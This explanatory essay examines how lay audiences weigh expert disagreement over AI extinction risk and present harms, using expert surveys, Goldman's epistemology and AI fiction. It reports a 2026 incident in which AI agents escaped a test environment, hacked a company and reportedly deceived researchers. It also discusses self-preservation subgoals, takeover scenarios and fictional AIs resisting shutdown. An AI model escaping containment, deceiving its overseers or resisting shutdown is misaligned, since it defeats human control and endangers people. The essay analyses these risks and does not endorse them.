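# How the Public Understands and Judges Warnings of AI Catastrophe and Accounts of Present Harm

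## The positions and the people who hold them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required a human mind, such as recognising faces, translating and writing. It drew wide public attention after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in fluent prose. Specialists have since argued publicly about how dangerous AI is. Some warn that it could kill everyone, others want to deal first with the harm it has already done to people, and still others think the catastrophe will not happen. Most of the people listening are a lay audience, who have no specialist training in AI and cannot check the technical claims themselves.

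### Extinction, present harm and doubt

The catastrophic-risk position is the view that advanced AI could plausibly cause human extinction, permanent disempowerment or mass death, and that this risk deserves priority now. People who hold it often speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, is the best known of them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He has since won a Nobel Prize.

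Hinton argues that an AI system could threaten people without being malicious. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, relays an example Hinton gave in September 2026, in which someone tells an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own benefit, so more intelligence might help. But Hinton still expects a system much smarter than its makers to take control from them much of the time, because that is how to get things done. Taking control is then a subgoal, a step the system works out for itself to reach the goal it was given. Specialists call the general idea instrumental convergence, which Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, explains as the prediction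 that advanced systems will tend to pursue common subgoals such as self-preservation. Hinton also worries about rulers who would deliberately give an AI harmful goals.

Others go further than he does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hostile Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, summarizes this camp's argument that the machine would kill people without hating them, because they "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." One expert whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center quotes in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless the world changes course. The expert thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and that it could happen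 suddenly, through a rogue AI, or gradually, as people lose their influence.

The present-harms position is the view that harms already occurring or close at hand, such as bias, disinformation and job loss, deserve priority. Two of its leading advocates are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They co-wrote a paper, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, on the risks of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on vast quantities of it. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Bender listed the harms as polluted information, bias repeated on a large scale, exploited workers, oppressive surveillance, and the theft of data and creative work. She still held this view in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted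 her on companies that say "look over here" while environmental destruction and labour exploitation go on.

One can hold the position without Bender's scorn for the other side. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers' resources shrink. This claim about priorities would still hold even if Hinton turned out to be right about the long run, provided the extreme risks are far enough away.

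The sceptical position is that catastrophe from AI is very unlikely, remote or not grounded in evidence. Its most prominent holder is LeCun, the third of the Turing Award winners, who was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned, and he told her that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports him telling journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. He said that current systems understand the physical world poorly and, outside mathematics and programming, mostly repeat knowledge that people have already gathered. He also expects progress to come gradually across many fields, so he rules out the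 sudden arrival of a machine able to dominate everyone.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Hinton stresses that the agents, whose task was to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the human researchers. LeCun answers that they did "exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed enclosures, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The two men largely agree that the agents were pursuing the task they had been given, but disagree about whether good engineering can go on containing such systems as they grow more capable. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar divide, with their beliefs clustering around a view of AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable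 agent.

### Fears that go together, and a word that misleads

A person can fear both extinction and bias, and Hinton comes close to doing so. In his October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*, as reported in iefimerida's Greek article *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, he also warns of mass unemployment and a huge gap between rich and poor.

People can just as easily doubt that AI will cause extinction and worry about its present harms. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, tells readers that they need not fear human extinction within five years. He also says that AI is already causing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. The catastrophic-risk and present-harms positions compete over priority, because each includes the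 claim that its own danger should come first, and nobody can put both first.

The phrase "near-term" hides this competition. In BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that disaster scenarios had drawn attention from "the near-term harms of AI", meaning harms that already existed. Some of the people he was criticising, though, think the disaster itself is near. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that employees there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hinton told reporters the same month that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. A survey respondent who selects "near-term risks" could therefore mean biased hiring programs or human extinction within a few years.

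The ambiguity also affects the argument. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) held that other risks from AI were as important as extinction and much more urgent, partly because they thought most people warning about runaway AI believed it was "a way off yet". A reader who accepts LeCun's view of the technology has reason to grant this premise about timing, but one who accepts Coxon's dates does not.

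### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a signed, one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to open up discussion and to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that those experts could see they were not alone. The one-sentence statement gives no mechanism, date, probability or remedy, so its force for a lay reader comes almost entirely from the names of the people who signed it.

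Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the congressman Ted Lieu. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had not signed. The three company heads had not signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for much more than the new statement did, a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

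The statement's wording changed as soon as it was publicized. The signatories had ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but had not compared how likely each was to cause extinction. The Center for AI Safety's press release headline put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Vice told readers that, according to the statement, AI had as much of a possibility of causing extinction as pandemics and nuclear war.

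Critics responded within hours, and many questioned the company heads' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) cited its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" is good marketing for a man in Altman's position, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The newspaper also cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected a link to the executives' calls for regulation; social media companies had asked for rules before and then got a say in writing them. Bender called the statement a media stunt.

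The suspicion is somewhat plausible for Altman. It is much less so for Hinton, who had left Google that spring to speak freely, or for the many academics who signed. The critics also disagree about whether the warnings are good marketing. LeCun, himself a critic of the warnings, told Forlini in 2026 that saying AI can kill us all is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Hinton raised the opposite suspicion, that Nvidia, which sells the chips for training AI, has a commercial interest in playing the danger down.

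Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why people would go on releasing and improving a technology that frightens them so much. She noted that AI, unlike a tsunami, has makers who could slow it down. Lazar and colleagues argued more sharply that if the executives thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This shows that the executives' actions are inconsistent with their warnings, but not whether the actions or the warnings are mistaken.

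Other critics objected to what the sentence left out. Lazar and colleagues thought "risk from AI" suggested a machine acting on its own, and argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same damage far sooner. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, objected to setting a hypothetical danger beside pandemics and climate change, which were already hurting millions of people, though the signatories had not mentioned climate change. She also thought the statement drew attention away from questions such as consent to the use of data. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, asked why a problem had to threaten extinction to matter.

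The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the BBC in response that people should not set present concerns against future ones, because work on current problems can help with later ones. Researchers later tested by experiment whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, and Narayanan has since said that he was wrong on this question.

Sceptics disputed the danger itself. LeCun wrote that the most common reaction of AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming". In his letter *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng, another well-known computer scientist, said he had real respect for some of the signatories but asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead. Researchers at the same institution also disagreed. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works, objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* to the focus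 on a rogue superintelligence, meaning a machine smarter than people. Lay readers who wanted to follow the experts could therefore find distinguished ones on both sides.

### "Doomer", "accelerationist" and p(doom)

Newspapers and social media have shorter names for the parties. A "doomer" thinks AI will probably, or quite possibly, end in catastrophe. An "accelerationist" wants AI development to go faster, and "effective accelerationism" is a loose online movement with that aim. Field treats both labels as name-calling, and people seldom agree on whom they fit. Hinton, whom many would consider the leading doomer, told the *Guardian* that he is not one, since he also thinks AI could bring a wonderful future. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, writes of "Doomer Dario" Amodei, who runs a company that builds some of the most capable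 AI systems in the world.

The two labels are also not true opposites, because one describes an expectation and the other a wish about how fast AI should develop. Bender fits neither, since she dismisses predictions of doom and wants to rein in the companies. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and on interviews with AI professionals. It describes a moral debate over whether to slow AI down or speed it up, in which people on the cautious side stress bias as well as dystopia. People who hold the catastrophic-risk and present-harms positions can thus both want to slow AI down, for different reasons.

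P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field gives extremes of 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for LeCun. These figures express how confident each person feels after weighing the arguments, and are not measurements. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check the method against thousands of earlier days, but nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences to check a p(doom) against.

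Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, attacked Hinton on this ground in October 2026. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes him on Hinton's figure of 10% or more: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton accepts that nobody can calculate the risk accurately, but thinks this also undermines Huang's confidence. He uses the number as a signal, and in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* he compares it to a 10% chance that a bus will crash, saying nobody who heard that would get on.

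The two men also disagree less directly than it seems. Huang has said there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030, while the figure he attacks is for catastrophic consequences and has no date, so a person could agree with both. Anyone comparing two p(doom) figures needs to know whether each covers extinction alone or also a permanent loss of control, and by what year.

### What people have heard, what they believe and whom they trust

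Reports on public opinion often fail to distinguish between awareness, belief and trust. Awareness is whether people have come across a claim. Belief is whether they think it is true, or how likely they think it is. Trust is about whose word they would take on the subject.

Coxon's post went viral and put effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI, in the headlines. Forlini notes that the general public had barely heard of the movement before. This rise in awareness doesn't show how many of the new readers were persuaded. Even specialists can hold beliefs about AI risk without knowing much about the ideas involved. About three quarters of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though most had at best heard of instrumental convergence.

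Members of the public can also take a warning of AI catastrophe seriously while distrusting the executives who repeat it. Hinton and Altman signed the same one-sentence warning in 2023. In 2026, according to iefimerida, Hinton said that he does not trust Altman at all, and that Altman and other company heads know the dangers but prefer the money.

Trust also depends on the subject. Marcus thinks Coxon, after about three years inside the two companies, is a good source on what people there are thinking. He adds that some of what Coxon says is speculation and some is outside his expertise, and he thinks the media too rarely make that distinction. A viewer might reasonably believe Coxon about views inside the companies but look elsewhere for the probability of extinction.

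## How a non-expert can choose between disagreeing experts

Philosophers call the lay reader's difficulty the novice/two-expert problem, and Goldman (2001) gave it its standard form in *Experts*. A novice hears two people who seem to be experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or is not confident enough in that opinion to judge the experts by it, and cannot become an expert before deciding. Goldman asked whether the novice can still have good reasons for believing one expert over the other.

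The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answered that people can lack an expert's reasons and still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. A juror who did not see a crime, for example, can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman suggested five sources of evidence for judging experts: how they argue, how many other experts agree with them, how third parties rate their competence, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

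A reader faced with Hinton and LeCun can try all five. It isn't obvious, though, that either man is an expert on human extinction.

### Experts on a danger that has not occurred

By Goldman's definition, an expert must have many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to find true answers to new questions about it. Hinton and LeCun clearly meet this standard for neural networks, since systems built on their ideas work. Nobody can yet apply the standard to AI catastrophe, because nobody knows which beliefs about it are true. If two people give opposite answers to the main questions in a field, at most one of them is an expert by this standard.

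Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which someone who knows the evidence and the arguments counts as an expert even if their conclusion is wrong. This sense is more useful here, but it makes different researchers experts on different parts of the subject. Field found that 58% of the surveyed experts had at most heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. AI safety researchers knew such ideas better, but were less familiar with difficult concepts from ordinary machine learning. There were only about ten of them in the sample, and most came from a single safety fellowship. The least worried experts knew the least about safety research, which could mean that studying the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to study them.

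A later overview, also titled *Experts*, describes a different approach, in which an expert is someone who can help laypeople in their thinking. Helping here means succeeding, so a reader would again need to know whose answers are right to identify an expert.

Judging the danger also takes knowledge of several subjects. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that AI could design nasty viruses, launch devastating cyberattacks and cause chaos just by talking to people. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists, and whether governments would stop a reckless company is one for people who study governments. Neither Hinton nor LeCun has special authority on these questions because of a prize for neural networks.

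### Arguments and credentials

Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only specialists can check them. But a novice can still watch how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

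This helps a little with the July 2026 hacking incident. LeCun replied that the agents were only following instructions. Even a reader who knows no computer science can see that this doesn't answer Hinton's carbon dioxide example, because the system in that example is also pursuing the goal someone gave it. But whether better enclosures would hold more capable systems is an esoteric question, and the reader can't settle it by watching the two men argue.

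Most readers don't see the experts argue with each other. They see quotations from separate interviews, and if Hinton seems to have no answer to LeCun, the journalist may not have asked him for one or may have cut it. A staged event such as the 2023 Munk debate, in which LeCun took part, comes closer to the kind of exchange Goldman had in mind.

Credentials help even less in choosing between Hinton and LeCun. Goldman treats a degree or a prize as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Hinton and LeCun won the Turing Award together. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize, but the committee honoured discoveries he made about neural networks decades ago and did not assess his forecasts. Credentials can help a reader ignore someone with no training in AI, but both men have that training.

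### What AI researchers say in surveys

If two equally credible experts disagree, a reader can check what the rest of the field thinks. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, in October 2023. One version of their extinction question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large figures.

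AI Impacts, the organisation behind this series of surveys, ran another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median on the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

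On this evidence, the typical researcher is closer to Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", than to LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero. The comparison with Hinton is rough because he was talking about AI killing everyone within a decade, while the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

The results also depend heavily on wording. Respondents in the 2024 round gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds much the same, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in the 2023 round. If a change of wording can move researchers' forecasts by half a century, their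 estimates of the probability of extinction may not be very stable either.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They add that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing and discusses the influence of effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the series, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, perhaps partly because her team had not described them fully enough.

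O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3.4% of answers to the question mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% of the researchers thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

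The 3.4% leaves out some closely related fears. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). Some answers fell into more than one category, so all four together cover at most about a tenth of the answers, which is still a small minority.

The UCL survey and the AI Impacts surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misuse, which is already happening. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that many researchers find a catastrophe plausible, and the UCL survey suggests that in 2024 few of them gave it priority.

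In smaller surveys, the answers depend heavily on which experts are asked. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Of those who responded, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement with that statement was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

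*Catastrophe* also has more than one meaning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The 272 participants judged that, with business as usual, 18 out of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

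All of these researchers answered before the July 2026 hack. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a later poll, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 30% of the 103 researchers polled found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small, and "major risk" too vague, to show whether opinion has shifted since the summer.

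### Whether the experts agree independently

Even an accurate count of the experts on each side can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe him than his word alone.

Probability theory shows why. When expert A issues a warning, a reader should multiply the odds that the danger is real by this ratio:

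P(A warns, if the danger is real) ÷ P(A warns, if it is not)

If expert B then warns too, the reader should multiply again, by a ratio that takes A's warning into account:

P(B warns, given that A did and the danger is real) ÷ P(B warns, given that A did and it is not)

If B repeats everything A says, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also don't change if B agrees with A only 80% of the time, as long as B is equally likely to agree whether A is right or wrong. B's agreement counts as evidence only if B would have been less likely to agree had A been wrong.

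Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the danger is real, or a 10% probability. Three experts then warn of it, and each is twice as likely to do so if the danger is real than if it isn't. If the experts are independent, the reader should double the odds three times, which gives 8 to 9, or 47%. If two of them are only following the third, the reader should double the odds once, which gives 2 to 9, or 18%. An independent sceptic who is twice as likely to dismiss the danger if it isn't real would halve the odds in either case, lowering the probability from 47% to 31% or from 18% to 10%.

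The numbers are invented, but the problem came up in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that after Coxon resigned with his warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

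Several of these people have worked at the same few companies, and all of them had seen the same news about the July hack, though they were not simply copying a number from one another. Goldman thinks such shared influences are common among people in one field, so he rejected the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that a novice may assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. He accepts that an expert who learns of a danger from a colleague can still add weight to the warning by looking for flaws in the colleague's reasons and finding none. Christiano may well have done this, but a newspaper reader can hardly check.

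The reader also hears mainly from people who chose to speak. Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that, by Palisade's own account, it found them through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. A large company will probably have a few alarmed employees whether or not the danger is real, so finding twelve is much weaker evidence of danger than if twelve employees picked at random were all alarmed.

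All of this applies equally to doubt. Ten engineers who dismiss the danger because LeCun does add nothing to LeCun.

Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion that depends on another expert's can still add evidence. He thinks Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. This seems possible, for instance when a follower is good at choosing whom to follow. If many able students picked Hinton over his rivals because his ideas kept working, their choice is some evidence that his views are reliable, though more so on neural networks than on extinction.

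### Whether the warnings are marketing

Goldman considers experts' interests some of the easiest evidence for a novice to find. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference could arise without anyone lying, because an interest can distort a sincere opinion.

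Critics of the 2023 statement saw this kind of interest behind AI companies' warnings, which they called good marketing. Two years earlier, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel had coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated sales claims and turns them into threats. By this reasoning, someone who warns of a superhuman machine has already agreed that the company can build one. Vinsel's point also applies to critics with nothing to sell, who can spread a company's exaggerations without meaning to.

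The obvious reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that many of the people who give them lose by it. Hinton gave up his position at Google, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the marketing charge is hard to defend, because a company that used fear to sell its products would want them to sound more alarmed in public.

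A personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Warning can also bring rewards, such as book sales, donations or, in Coxon's case, 24 million views. People who stay at AI labs can't point to such a sacrifice. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. A reader can't tell whether that is his reason for staying or a justification for it.

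One can make the same charge against company sceptics, as Hinton did against Nvidia. LeCun's former employer, Meta, had much to lose from strict regulation, and his new company is developing an alternative to today's language models, so he would benefit if people decided those models were a dead end. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which is some evidence of a general pattern. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies' staff as a whole are talking up the danger. But people in firms may be calmer because they know the systems better.

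Goldman's rule is that if a novice has strong evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other. If we consider only financial interests, the rule favours Hinton, who is retired, over LeCun, who runs a company. Hinton's advantage is small, because people also grow attached to opinions they have defended in public for years, and both men have done that.

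Whole fields can be biased too. Goldman warns that a research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect. AI safety researchers depend on donors and employers who think the danger is serious, and AI developers depend on investors who hope it can be managed. If the members of either group share a bias, a non-expert can't treat each member's opinion as independent evidence.

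### Past predictions

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise, even to people who don't understand the method.

Predictions of extinction can't be tested this way. If Hinton's warning comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it. If nothing happens by 2036, that won't refute him either, because a 10% chance of disaster within the decade leaves a 90% chance of avoiding it. Survival also wouldn't refute Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade, because the claim is only that it could. Williams's estimate of 70% within three years is easier to test, but only if governments and companies don't intervene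 before then.

The remaining option is to compare the two men's predictions on related questions. Hinton and LeCun both stuck with neural networks when most of their field had given up on them, and both were right. But Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train them. LeCun said in 2022 that a language model would never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Hinton expected too much of AI and LeCun too little, and they still differ in roughly that way, so a reader could use one of these mistakes to argue against either man.

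AI researchers as a group have a similar problem. According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2016 survey gave 2061 as the year by which machines were as likely as not to outperform people at every task. By the end of 2024 the date had moved to 2042, and most of that change came between 2022 and 2023. If the newer forecast is more accurate, the 2016 respondents badly underestimated the speed of progress. Later respondents may be making the same mistake or overcorrecting for it.

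The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build a proper record of who predicts AI accurately. It asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific numerical predictions and scores them as the results come in, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Readers may eventually learn who is good at predicting AI's progress over a few years, but they would still have to assume that the same people are good at predicting catastrophe.

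### How people decide in practice

Few readers will work through likelihood ratios. Psychologists have found that people usually rely on cues, such as a title, a famous employer or a confident manner. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. One article, on atomic submarines, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students were more likely to change their minds when they thought the source was credible. A month later the difference had largely disappeared, apparently because they remembered the claim better than where it came from.

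Researchers who study source credibility usually divide it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness, which pollsters have since measured for AI scientists and AI companies. These correspond roughly to Goldman's questions about competence and interests, but they describe what an audience believes about a speaker, which may be false. A listener can rate someone high on one and low on the other, as Hinton does with Altman.

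People rely on cues most when they have little reason or ability to examine the arguments. Richard Petty and colleagues showed this in 1981 by giving students a report on a plan for a compulsory final exam. Students who thought the exam would start in ten years, after they had left, judged the plan mainly by whether the report came from a Princeton professor or a high-school class. Those who expected to take the exam themselves paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. People who think AI extinction is a remote problem are therefore likely to judge by who the experts are, while those who think it could happen within five years have more reason to study the arguments but will soon reach the esoteric ones.

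Listeners also consider a speaker's motives when deciding whether to believe them. Alice Eagly and colleagues found in 1978 that speakers were more persuasive when they took a position that their audience or background gave them reason to avoid. This should help an AI company's employee who warns about AI, but only with listeners who think the warning hurts the company, not with those who believe such warnings are marketing.

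## Fiction about AI and what it does to viewers

Many people met AI in films before they heard an expert warn about it. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang et al., 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. If films shape what people think AI is, they may also affect which experts people find believable.

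### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, sorted English-language Western stories about intelligent machines into four hopes and paired each with a fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal later used the scheme to survey the British public for *Scary Robots*.

People hope that AI will cure disease and let them live forever (immortality), but fear becoming more machine than human in the process (inhumanity). They hope machines will do the tedious work (ease), but fear that nobody will need human workers (obsolescence). In Pixar's *Wall-E*, machines look after the last humans so thoroughly that they hardly walk. People also hope for a perfect artificial companion (gratification), but fear they will come to prefer it to each other (alienation). *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, contains some of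 both this hope and this fear.

Finally, people hope AI will give their own side stronger weapons (dominance), but fear it will turn on them (uprising). In the *Terminator* films, the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its weapons, and Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. Cave and Dihal think that whatever would fulfil each hope would also make the matching fear possible.

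### Skynet and the experts' argument

Most advocates of the catastrophic-risk position reject the uprising plot, although their position sounds like it. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank, finds that nearly all serious writers on superintelligence dismiss the idea of machines that come to hate people. These writers see no reason for hatred, a human trait, to appear in a machine unprompted. They worry instead about indifference, as in Hinton's carbon dioxide example. Eden finds the premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for electricity, even less convincing, since he estimates that a body generates about as much electricity as a potato and needs far more upkeep.

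A dangerous AI would not need robots. The viruses and cyberattacks that Hinton describes require none, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were only software. Film-makers also want a hero who can fight back, so Skynet fails for decades to wipe out a human resistance, even with a nuclear arsenal. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect everyone to die, and their account includes no resistance.

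Eden is a little hard on the *Terminator* films, though. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks because its alarmed operators try to switch it off, which is close to specialists' prediction that advanced systems will adopt self-preservation as a subgoal. Skynet is also a program, and the robots are its weapons. The central computer in *I, Robot* seizes power because it concludes that people need protection from themselves. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Eden counts among the more rational stories, the ship's computer kills astronauts who might disconnect it and endanger the mission.

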